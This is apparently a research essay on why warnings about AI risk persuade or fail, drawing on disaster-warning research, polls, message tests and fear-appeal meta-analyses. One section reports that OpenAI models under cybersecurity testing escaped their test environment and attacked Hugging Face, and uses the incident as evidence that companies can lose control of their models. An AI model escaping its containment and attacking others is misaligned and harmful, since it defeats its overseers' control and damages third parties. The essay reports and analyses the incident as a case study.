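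AI developers are among the most prominent sources of warnings about AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in the organization's earlier survey agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed often thought that other problems were more urgent or that AI was not a threat yet.

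AI companies know more about their systems than outsiders do, but few Americans trust the companies' leaders, and listeners have reason to wonder why a company would sell something it considers so dangerous. Some conclude that the warning is a kind of advertisement. Quarantelli notes that people are less likely to believe a radio warning if the station then returns to its normal programmes than if it switches to emergency coverage. An AI company that launches a product soon after issuing a warning may weaken the warning in the same way.

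Someone who turns to independent researchers will hear very different opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher answers than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

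### Two studies of people hearing the arguments

Two small studies measured how people's estimates of AI risk changed after they heard arguments about it. Both asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, so they apply only partly to slow-onset risks.

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran four online polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* explains that each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to such an outcome, read one argument and then estimated it again. In the first poll, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same, though many of those who lowered them had called the argument fairly compelling. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates,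 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

The evidence is too weak to show that a single objection is enough to undo a warning. The first poll was tiny, AI Impacts did not randomly decide who saw counterarguments, and the answers were noisy. As a check, some people read a supposed argument for the danger of AI that was really about AI's contribution to music, and they rated it among the more compelling arguments.

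The argument that experts are worried did worst of all. A commenter on the post pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, whereas respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, so some respondents may have moved towards the experts by becoming less worried. This is a better explanation than the other possibility, that people don't care what experts think.

Kestin and Soares studied a live audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

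The average estimate rose by only 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The median overstates the change, because it moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers.

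The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and even before the talk their median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to look persuaded. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not attend the talk.

Both audiences encountered counterarguments, but only the Harvard audience heard someone answer them. That might explain why estimates fell in one study and rose in the other, but this is only a guess because the audiences differed in many other ways. A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive the warning alone, the warning with an objection, or the warning with the objection and a reply. If the guess is right, the reply should restore most of the belief that the objection removed.

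Neither study measured what people did afterward. In the earthquake research, the talking and reading that came after the warning mattered most, so it would be useful to ask the Harvard audience later whether they had looked anything up, discussed it with anyone or done anything about it.

### The Hugging Face incident and the dial tests

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited, but many observers called the incident a warning shot.

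Officials sought more information, much as warned households do. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes further confirmation on 26 August, when two independent research firms published reports alongside OpenAI's own. OpenAI also slowed its development of frontier models and helped organise an open letter of warning, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). It had at least changed its normal activity, which in Quarantelli's terms is like a station interrupting its programmes.

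A research firm called Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

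The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. As more details of the Hugging Face incident emerged, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. It reports that this made the script considerably more persuasive. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible, and many people were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before, so they were reacting to the account itself rather than to weeks of news coverage. The independent reports, which came out after the second round, can't have influenced them either.

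The result fits the idea that events convince people more readily than interested parties do, but it is weak evidence. The focus groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts. It also made other changes between the rounds, including adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Engagious wanted to find a message that would win support for AI regulation, so it had more reason to improve the script than to isolate the effect of one part.

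Even in the first round, people supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures included government testing of AI systems and a duty on companies to report incidents. If larger surveys find the same, campaigners may not need to settle the argument about catastrophe before asking people to support a policy.

One claim that Engagious included in the first script, that AI is making people dumber, did poorly for a different reason. People who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about its effect on children. This claim was the closest to the loss of skill that doctors or translators might suffer, and listeners seem to have checked it against their own experience and found no decline. For the second round, Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

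### Whether a sudden incident confirms a gradual risk

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its models. It is much weaker evidence of a slow loss of skills, work or influence. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

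Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief, or odds of 1 to 4, that companies can't reliably contain their models, and the same belief that AI is eroding people's skills. If the incident was five times as likely with the first claim true as with it false, the odds for that claim become 5 to 4, or about 56%. A model would be just as likely to break out of a test whether or not AI was eroding people's skills, so belief in the second claim should stay at 20%.

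The incident could still matter indirectly. People who had dismissed all warnings about AI as hype might take the remaining warnings more seriously after one proved right. People worried about losing influence over institutions might notice that, as Booth reports, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Incidents like this could also contribute to an accumulative collapse, but even perfect containment would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

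A sudden incident can also mislead people about a slower risk. After the Loma Prieta earthquake, some people in the Bay Area felt that they had survived "the big one". The USGS newspaper insert had to explain that the earthquake was only moderately big and had little bearing on whether another fault would slip. Likewise, people who picture the danger of AI as a break-in may feel reassured when companies build stronger test environments, even if nothing has changed at work or in schools.

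An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by having half of the participants read about the Hugging Face incident and half read something unrelated. The first group should become more worried about losing control of AI. If their worry about lost skills also rises, the incident is making warnings in general more credible. If it doesn't, people are treating the two risks as separate.

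Another study worth running would test whether a story about a slow harm can also be convincing. Engagious gave listeners a concrete event for loss of control but only a general claim for loss of skill. The decline in the Polish doctors' colonoscopy results could serve as a concrete example of the latter. Hearing about those doctors should make people more willing to question their own skills if they respond mainly to concrete cases, but it will make little difference if they were responding to the drama of an escape.

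## Deciding that the warning concerns oneself

For about half an hour, Ana believed that the flood was real but not that it would reach her house. She watched the news instead of packing, which was reasonable, because a flood that stopped at the end of the street would not have harmed her. She was stuck at the stage of personalisation, and people who hear warnings about AI may get stuck there too. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers aren't worried about their own.

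### What makes a hazard feel personal

Disaster researchers mostly measure people's sense of risk by asking them what harm they expect to suffer themselves, which Lindell and Perry call expected personal impacts. Someone may think a severe earthquake is likely and still expect little harm to herself, perhaps because she trusts her house to withstand it.

These expectations depend partly on experience, especially if it was recent, frequent or severe. Lindell and Perry count harm to relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues as well as first-hand experience. Expectations also depend on proximity, because people who live near a river have usually seen more floods and may reason that closer means riskier. Their judgements can be badly wrong, since many people can't say whether their home is in an official risk area. For a worker, the nearest equivalent to living near a river is having a job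 made up of tasks AI can do, and she has probably never seen an assessment of how exposed her job is.

Another influence is how often daily life brings a hazard to mind, which Lindell and Perry call hazard intrusiveness. In San Francisco, for example, a passing lorry that rattles the windows might make someone think of earthquakes. People who think about the hazard more often have also prepared more. This is a correlation, and preparing may itself make people think about earthquakes more.

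Many people encounter AI constantly, but mostly as a tool. An accountant who consults a chatbot ten times a day is reminded each time that it is useful. A friend's fruitless job search is more likely to remind her of the danger. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, about half said that AI affected their daily lives at least to some extent, much the same as a year earlier. Over that year, however, the share of workers who were worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. News and conversation may explain the increase better than direct contact with AI does. Researchers could test this by having workers keep a diary of their AI use, the reminders of danger they come across, and how worried they are about their own jobs. If the explanation is right, the reminders should predict worry better than hours of AI use do.

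Warnings about slow hazards, such as "AI will eliminate many jobs over the next twenty years", are also hard to personalise because they seldom name a specific place or time. Lindell and Perry observe that people who hear a general awareness campaign have no urgent need for answers, so they passively monitor the situation until the danger is imminent or the disaster has happened.

### Why a general belief predicts less

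A worker who is deciding whether to protect herself has to compare the cost with what she might save. She gains on average if:

her own chance of harm × her loss × share of the loss she would prevent > cost of the action

A worker's belief about how many jobs AI will eliminate affects her decision to prepare only through her belief about her own job. Suppose that losing it would cost her $40,000, and that a $4,000 course would halve the loss by helping her find another. The course is worth taking if her chance of losing the job is above 20%. She may be certain that AI will eliminate one in ten jobs in her occupation, but if she has no reason to think herself unusual, her own chance is 10%. The course would then save her $2,000 on average, so she can believe the warning completely and still sensibly decline the course. If she learns that the figure is three in ten at firms like hers, the average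 saving rises to $6,000 and the course becomes worthwhile.

Few people do this calculation, but the evidence from disasters broadly fits it. In the hurricane studies, expecting severe harm to oneself and one's household was among the most consistent predictors of evacuating. Lindell and Perry report that a sense of personal risk usually predicts long-term preparation too, although several studies found no link, and what people think of the precaution sometimes matters more.

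If personalisation matters for AI as it does for hurricanes, then among workers who agree that AI will reduce the number of jobs, those who worry about their own will save and retrain more than those who don't. If both groups do equally little, either personalisation matters less for AI or a later obstacle is keeping the worried workers from acting.

### Other people's jobs

Several recent polls can be used to compare what people expect for others with what they expect for themselves. Quinnipiac University asked about jobs in 2025 and 2026. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and asked whether AI's effect over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts, in a poll that Balara (2026) reported in April.

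| Subject of the questions | For the country or other people | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, April 2025 | 56% expected fewer opportunities | 21% of workers worried that theirs would become obsolete |
| Jobs, March 2026 | 70% expected fewer opportunities | 30% of workers worried that theirs would become obsolete |
| Effect over 20 years, February 2026 | 40% expected a negative effect on society | 31% expected a negative effect on themselves |
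| Daily life, April 2026 | 38% said AI hurts people's daily lives | 30% said it hurts their own personal lives |

Other polls give similar figures for jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 percentage points from a year before, though that question wasn't only about AI.

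Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, thinks people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine it hurting them. She may be right, but the gap between 70% and 30% doesn't prove it. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would any of the other 90% of workers who had expected to keep theirs. A drop in job opportunities is also a much milder prospect than one's whole job becoming obsolete.

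The Fox News questions are a fairer test, because people's daily lives are more or less everyone's personal lives taken together. Voters were less likely to say that AI hurt their own lives than other people's, but they were also less likely to say that it helped (26% for their own lives, 33% for other people's). "Hurt" led "helped" by 5 points for people in general and by 4 points for the voters themselves, so voters were hardly more optimistic about themselves and were mainly more likely to report no effect.

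Expectations about the future seem to differ more between society and oneself. In Pew Research Center's February survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 points for society but by 8 points for the respondents themselves. Respondents may have been optimistic about their own lives, or they may have been thinking of harms to elections or public debate, which they count as bad for society but not as something that happens to them.

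People can underestimate their own risk. In the radon experiment, homeowners thought their own homes less likely to be affected than the local figures implied. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes a similar pattern for climate change, which Americans still think will harm others more than themselves, even after considerable damage across the country. To find out whether workers do the same with AI, pollsters could ask them to estimate their own chance of losing their job to AI and the chance for a typical person in the same occupation. If workers are unbiased, the two averages should be about equal.

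Asking only about the respondent's own job may also miss a lot of personal concern. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in which about half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. That is much more than 30%, but we should expect some difference. If two workers in a household each have a 30% chance of being worried, independently of each other, at least one will be worried in 51% of such households (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The close match is partly luck, since households vary in size and couples influence each other. Still, disaster researchers have good reason to ask about the household. A retired woman, for example, may take a warning about jobs personally because of her son.

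### Making a distant risk feel closer

Campaigners often try to solve the problem by making a risk feel near. Psychologists call how remote something seems from oneself, here and now, psychological distance. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, lists four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance from the people affected, and doubt about whether the thing is real or likely. A warning that AI might one day replace clerks in another country describes something distant in all four ways.

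*Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who felt further from climate change were less concerned about it. But van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the literature and found little evidence that feeling distant from climate change is a major barrier to action. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead people to do more.

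*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. It compared 11 short exercises with a control group that read a passage of literature. The exercise in reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Belief was already at about 86, which left little room for it to rise. The exercise also increased support for climate policies among people who were already at least moderately convinced.

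Participants could then help the climate by searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, a tedious task. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. None of the 11 exercises increased the number of trees, and reducing psychological distance seemed to lower it. The exercises that lowered it were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased planting, but reducing distance wasn't one of them.

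One explanation is that seeing a threat as close changes how people decide whether to act, but doesn't necessarily lead them to act. In the two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging whether to support action, and people who thought about it as close relied more on fear. Fear may lead people to act, but it may also lead them to avoid thinking about the threat.

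Naming a place in a warning can help when the hazard threatens the household and the household can do something about it. For *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) worked with an Australian bank to email 12,985 homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. Half of the emails named the recipient's suburb, which doubled the share of people who clicked for advice on protecting their homes, from 0.48% to 0.96%. The result is encouraging for such a small change, but more than 99% of both groups didn't click, and the study didn't measure whether those who did followed the advice.

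A risk can also feel personal without feeling close, as a shortfall in one's own pension in 2060 might. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. Intentions to act increased most when people imagined themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Imagining the same for a fictional character had a smaller effect. Neither version made climate change seem nearer in time, place or social terms, but people who pictured themselves felt more anger, fear and a greater sense of risk.

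The experiment measured only intentions, which may not lead to action, as the tree-planting result showed. But it suggests that warnings about AI should focus less on when and where the harm will happen and more on helping listeners picture it happening to them. Asking an office worker to imagine her own job search should affect her plans more than telling her that firms in her town already use AI.

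Campaigners can also discourage public action by assuming that people see a risk as remote. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth that people see climate change this way may help explain why they underestimate how much others care about it, and people who think they are in a minority are less likely to organise. Since 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, it would be a mistake for campaigners to tell them that few people have noticed the risk.

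### Which messages about AI people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans. They used best-worst scaling, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Repeating this with different sets of messages shows how strongly people prefer each message to the others.

Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI could cause human extinction). Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and so saw each message three or four times on average. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

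The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it only measures which messages people say they prefer. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people if they heard it alone, and the highest-ranked might persuade hardly anyone to act. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can also distort the result, as when one line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and, like the firm that ran the dial tests, were looking for messages that would win support for regulation.

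They explain the ranking partly by personal relevance, since people engage more with risks they can relate to their own lives. Their results fit this explanation poorly. The people who responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children were 65 or older with adult children, and many must have been retired. People without children ranked the children theme second, perhaps because they were thinking of their families or simply cared about other people.

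Personal relevance can't fully explain the low score for existential risk either, because human extinction would kill the respondent and everyone she loves. She may doubt that it will happen or be unable to picture it. In the PADM's terms, she may have stopped at asking whether the threat is real, before asking whether she needs to protect herself. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people also avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people perceive AI risk.

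### Whether one worry crowds out another

If near harms are more compelling, talk of extinction might waste the public's attention, or even distract from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

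The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used it. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for present harm rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

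*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online essay, uses this study to support the stronger claim that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The evidence for that is thin, since the spillover in the first experiment had mostly faded by the third. The experiments also can't rule out the kind of distraction that occurs when stories compete for a front page or bills for a legislature's time, because five headlines in an online survey don't compete for space in that way.

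Hoes and Gilardi asked respondents about AI's effects in general, not its effects on them personally, so the results concern belief more than personalisation. Their article also does not establish whether headlines about present harms increase concern about existential ones, which anyone planning to warn people about near harms first and larger ones later needs to know.

### A loss that falls on the public

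Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with near harms. They hope that people worried about jobs and children will demand safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, and that these measures will also help prevent catastrophes. They compare this with the environmental movement, which combined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They admit that this approach could stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

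The plan is plausible for dangerous AI systems, but less so for gradual disempowerment, which wasn't among the six themes. Institutions could stop needing people even if every AI system passed its tests and audits. A public that worried only about wages might accept an income funded by taxes on AI, which would replace lost pay without restoring people's influence.

Gradual disempowerment is also unusually hard to personalise. If Ana lost her job, she could picture the missed mortgage payment. It is much less clear what she would picture if her government came to need taxpayers less. Suppose that 50 million voters share control of public decisions equally, and AI companies then take over half of that control. Ana's share falls from one fifty-millionth to one hundred-millionth, a change she would hardly notice even though the public has lost half its power. If she asks the usual question about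 a warning, whether it will affect her household, the answer may be no, at least for years. Her income might even rise in the meantime. People who lose a skill to AI may not notice either, but that loss is personal and they can test for it.

A speaker could describe the public loss as a personal one, for example by asking parents what would keep the local school open if the government no longer needed educated workers. That gives parents something to imagine, but the consequence is speculative, and a sceptical listener could point that out.

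An experiment could compare this message with a warning about jobs and with a general account of gradual disempowerment. Participants would then rate the risk to their own jobs and the risk that people like them will lose influence over government. The jobs warning will probably raise the job-risk rating and leave the influence rating almost unchanged. If it raised both, that would support starting with near harms.

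It might well increase both. In focus groups, some of the people most worried about their jobs already described AI as part of a wider loss of control, and many respondents in a related survey saw technological change as something that happens to them. Such people may connect losing work more readily with losing influence than with extinction.

Some people may not need to expect personal harm before they act on a warning. In that five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call World Guardians, who were almost twice as likely as average to worry about AI making life harder for future generations but felt their own jobs were fairly safe. They also voted and signed petitions more than most. The researchers defined the group partly by its members' concern and political activity, so the combination doesn't show that the concern caused the activity. If such people do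 respond to a warning about lost influence while expecting no harm to their own households, personalisation is less necessary for political action than for leaving a flood plain.

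## Choosing something to do and doing it

Once Ana realised that the flood would probably reach her house, she had a plan within twenty minutes, because her sister had room on the hill and the road was still dry. Someone who accepts a warning about AI and her job has no such obvious option. She has answered the PADM's first two questions, but she may take much longer to work out what she could do and which option is best, which are the next two. If she finds no good answer, a more frightening warning probably won't help.

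### What people think of the action

Two beliefs about an action matter here. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A person can have one without the other. A bookkeeper may be sure she could finish a course in data analysis but doubt that anyone will hire data analysts in five years.

Lindell and Perry argue that researchers should study people's views of precautions as closely as their views of hazards. They draw on the theory of reasoned action, which holds that people's attitude to doing something about a thing predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the thing itself. For example, a homeowner's opinion of bolting her house to its foundation should be a better guide to whether she will do it than her opinion of earthquakes.

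In the reviewed studies, people were more likely to take a precaution if they thought it would protect people and property or be useful for other purposes. They were generally a little less likely to take precautions that required more money, time, skill, effort or cooperation, but these links were smaller than expected and not statistically significant. However, most of the precautions studied were cheap, so the results are a poor guide to whether these requirements would deter people from something as demanding as changing careers.

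People's sense of threat sometimes predicts little about whether they intend to protect themselves. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (Heath, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports telephone surveys of a petrochemical town in 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012, with 400 residents each time. Of the PADM's core perceptions, residents' views of sheltering indoors and of stakeholder norms (roughly, what the people and organisations involved ought to do) predicted whether they intended to shelter during a chemical release, but their perceptions of the threat did not. Their intentions were also linked to their perceptions of Wally Wise Guy, a mascot who advises people to shelter.

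The surveys cover one town and measure intentions. They also can't establish that Wally persuaded anybody, since people who already meant to shelter may have liked him better. Everyone in the town lived near the same plants, so residents may have differed little in how threatened they felt. If so, threat could hardly explain why some intended to shelter and others didn't. The finding therefore suggests only that a sense of threat may not distinguish people who will act from those who won't, not that it is unnecessary.

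Whom people hold responsible also affects what they do. Lindell and Perry report that people who once relied mainly on the federal government to cope with earthquakes later came to see preparation as their own responsibility, and that those who feel responsible for protecting themselves prepare more for earthquakes and tornadoes. It is less clear that people should feel responsible for protecting themselves from AI risks. A worker is the only person who can build up her own savings, but she can't write safety rules for AI companies. People who hold the government responsible for AI risks will probably do less to protect themselves and put more pressure on politicians. If they did less of both, campaigners would have good reason to worry about telling people that the government must act.

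### Seeing others prepare

The best evidence on what gets households to prepare comes from a US telephone survey that Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) describe in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*. Interviewers reached 3,300 households between April 2007 and February 2008, with a response rate of 35%. They asked which of four precautions people had taken: making an emergency plan, storing supplies, buying safety equipment and copying important documents. They also asked whether people knew anyone else who had taken each one, what information they had received and how effective they thought the precautions were.

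Seeing others prepare was the strongest predictor of preparing. With the other factors in the model held constant, people had taken about one more precaution for every three more they had seen someone else take. Hearing or reading about a precaution had about half that effect. Searching for information and discussing it had a weaker effect than either.

Wood and colleagues think people copy their neighbours partly because seeing someone take a precaution makes it seem effective, but their figures suggest that this is a small part of the explanation. In their model, the link from seeing others prepare to believing in the precautions has a strength of 0.18, as does the link from that belief to preparing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.03, compared with a direct effect of 0.33. People may copy one another because seeing others prepare reminds them to act, because they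 want to fit in, or because a neighbour can explain where to buy bottled water. A single survey also can't rule out that people who have prepared notice other people's preparations more, or choose friends who are like them.

The same six researchers found that people's sense of risk had no significant direct effect on preparing for terrorism (Bourque, Regan and colleagues, 2012, *An Examination of the Effect of Perceived Risk on Preparedness Behavior*). It worked largely through what people knew, how effective they thought the precautions were, and whether they looked into the subject. Wood and colleagues conclude that campaigns should concentrate on telling people what to do, instead of describing the risk and hoping they will work out the rest.

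*Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics* (Sutton, Fischer and Wood, 2021) tested this advice with 273 students. Some read a real tornado warning from Twitter that gave the place, time and possible damage but no instructions. Others read one of three versions that added instructions, such as moving to an interior room on the lowest floor. The students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

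| Average rating | Original warning | Versions with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 3.10 | 4.05 to 4.28 |
| Response efficacy | 3.09 | 3.95 to 4.18 |
| Belief in the warning | 4.36 | 4.38 to 4.62 (no clear difference) |
| Likelihood of looking for more information first | 3.64 | 3.76 to 3.88 (no clear difference) |

The instructions greatly increased both kinds of efficacy without changing whether students believed the warning. But part of the increase comes from how the researchers measured efficacy. They asked students whether the actions in the warning would keep them safe, and the original warning contained no actions, so students who read it could hardly give more than a middling answer. The instructions also did not make students less inclined to search for more information, although longer phone alerts had done so in the 2018 milling experiments. Some people evidently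 want to check a warning even when it includes instructions.

### Fear with and without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing the harm that will follow if people don't act. The extended parallel process model predicts how people will respond to such messages. According to SBCC Implementation Kits' *The Extended Parallel Process Model*, people who feel threatened and believe they can do something effective will try to control the danger. People who feel threatened but see no effective action will try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the threat exists. People who feel no threat have little reason to act, even if they know how.

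Researchers have combined many tests of fear appeals in meta-analyses. They usually report the effect as *d*, the difference in average scores between the group that saw the fear appeal and a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the fear appeal scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied a much stricter standard and kept only six studies, all of which varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In those studies, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is the largest attempt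 to separate self-efficacy from response efficacy, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people.

| Meta-analysis | What the figure describes | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeals with any statement about efficacy | 0.43 |
| Peters and colleagues | Effect of threat on behaviour when efficacy is high | 0.31 |
| Peters and colleagues | Effect of efficacy on behaviour when threat is high | 0.71 |
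| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals that said the action works | 0.35 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals that did not mention whether it works | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals that said people can do it | 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals that did not mention whether they can | 0.31 |

Telling people that an action works (response efficacy) seems to make a fear appeal about twice as effective, but telling them that they can do it (self-efficacy) seems to add nothing. This surprised Bigsby and Albarracín, because the main theories hold that a message needs both. The result for self-efficacy is less secure than the sample size suggests. Only one of the studies that experimentally varied efficacy information varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. Most of the recommended actions were also ordinary health precautions, which many people may already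 have felt able to take.

The results don't all agree. In an experiment on preventing chronic disease, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, adding coping advice to information about the threat did not significantly increase people's intentions to change, although the researchers accept that their sample may have been too small. There is also less evidence about behaviour than about intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one measured behaviour. That study found that a frightening flipchart led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without the fear appeal.

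The effect of a warning varies with its topic and with how often people must act, and both matter for AI. Bigsby and Albarracín found the weakest effect, 0.06, for messages about the environment or society, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. At 0.06, the average person who saw the message is ahead of only about 52% of those who didn't. The difference may partly arise because one person can get a mammogram but can't clean a river, and gradual disempowerment is much more like an environmental problem than like cancer. *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015) reports that Tannenbaum's team found fear appeals especially effective for actions that people need to take only once. Keeping up a skill takes years of practice, which a single warning is unlikely to motivate.

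However, there is little evidence that frightening messages usually backfire. Tannenbaum's team found no sign that fear appeals produced worse results than saying nothing. Bigsby and Albarracín expected messages that cast doubt on the recommended action to do harm, but their effects did not differ significantly from those of messages that left the subject out. A public warning about AI that offers no remedy is more likely to achieve little than to make matters worse.

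### What someone worried about AI could do

The table below lists some actions an office worker could take. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how well most of these actions protect people from slow-onset AI risks.

| Action | Likely effect | Cost | Visibility to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save several months' pay | Softens the loss of a job, whatever the cause | High on a low income | Almost none |
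| Retrain for other work | Large if AI doesn't reach that work too | Money and perhaps years | Family and colleagues notice |
| Do one task a week without AI | Probably slows the loss of that skill, and may reveal it | An hour or two a week | None unless people mention it |
| Press an employer, with colleagues, to keep training beginners | Could protect a whole department | Time, and some risk to one's standing | High at work |
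| Sign a petition | Tiny alone | Minutes | A public count of signatures |
| Vote for a candidate because of AI | Tiny alone | Low, but may mean giving up other priorities | People see the result, not the reason |
| Attend a hearing on a local data centre | Sometimes considerable, because few people attend | An evening or more | High in the area |

Saving is useful for other purposes, an advantage that Lindell and Perry describe. A worker who saves because of AI and never loses her job can still spend the money on a new boiler. Retraining is riskier because its response efficacy depends on a forecast that experts disagree about. Doing a task without AI takes little effort and suits people who doubt the warning, since it may show them whether they have lost any skill.

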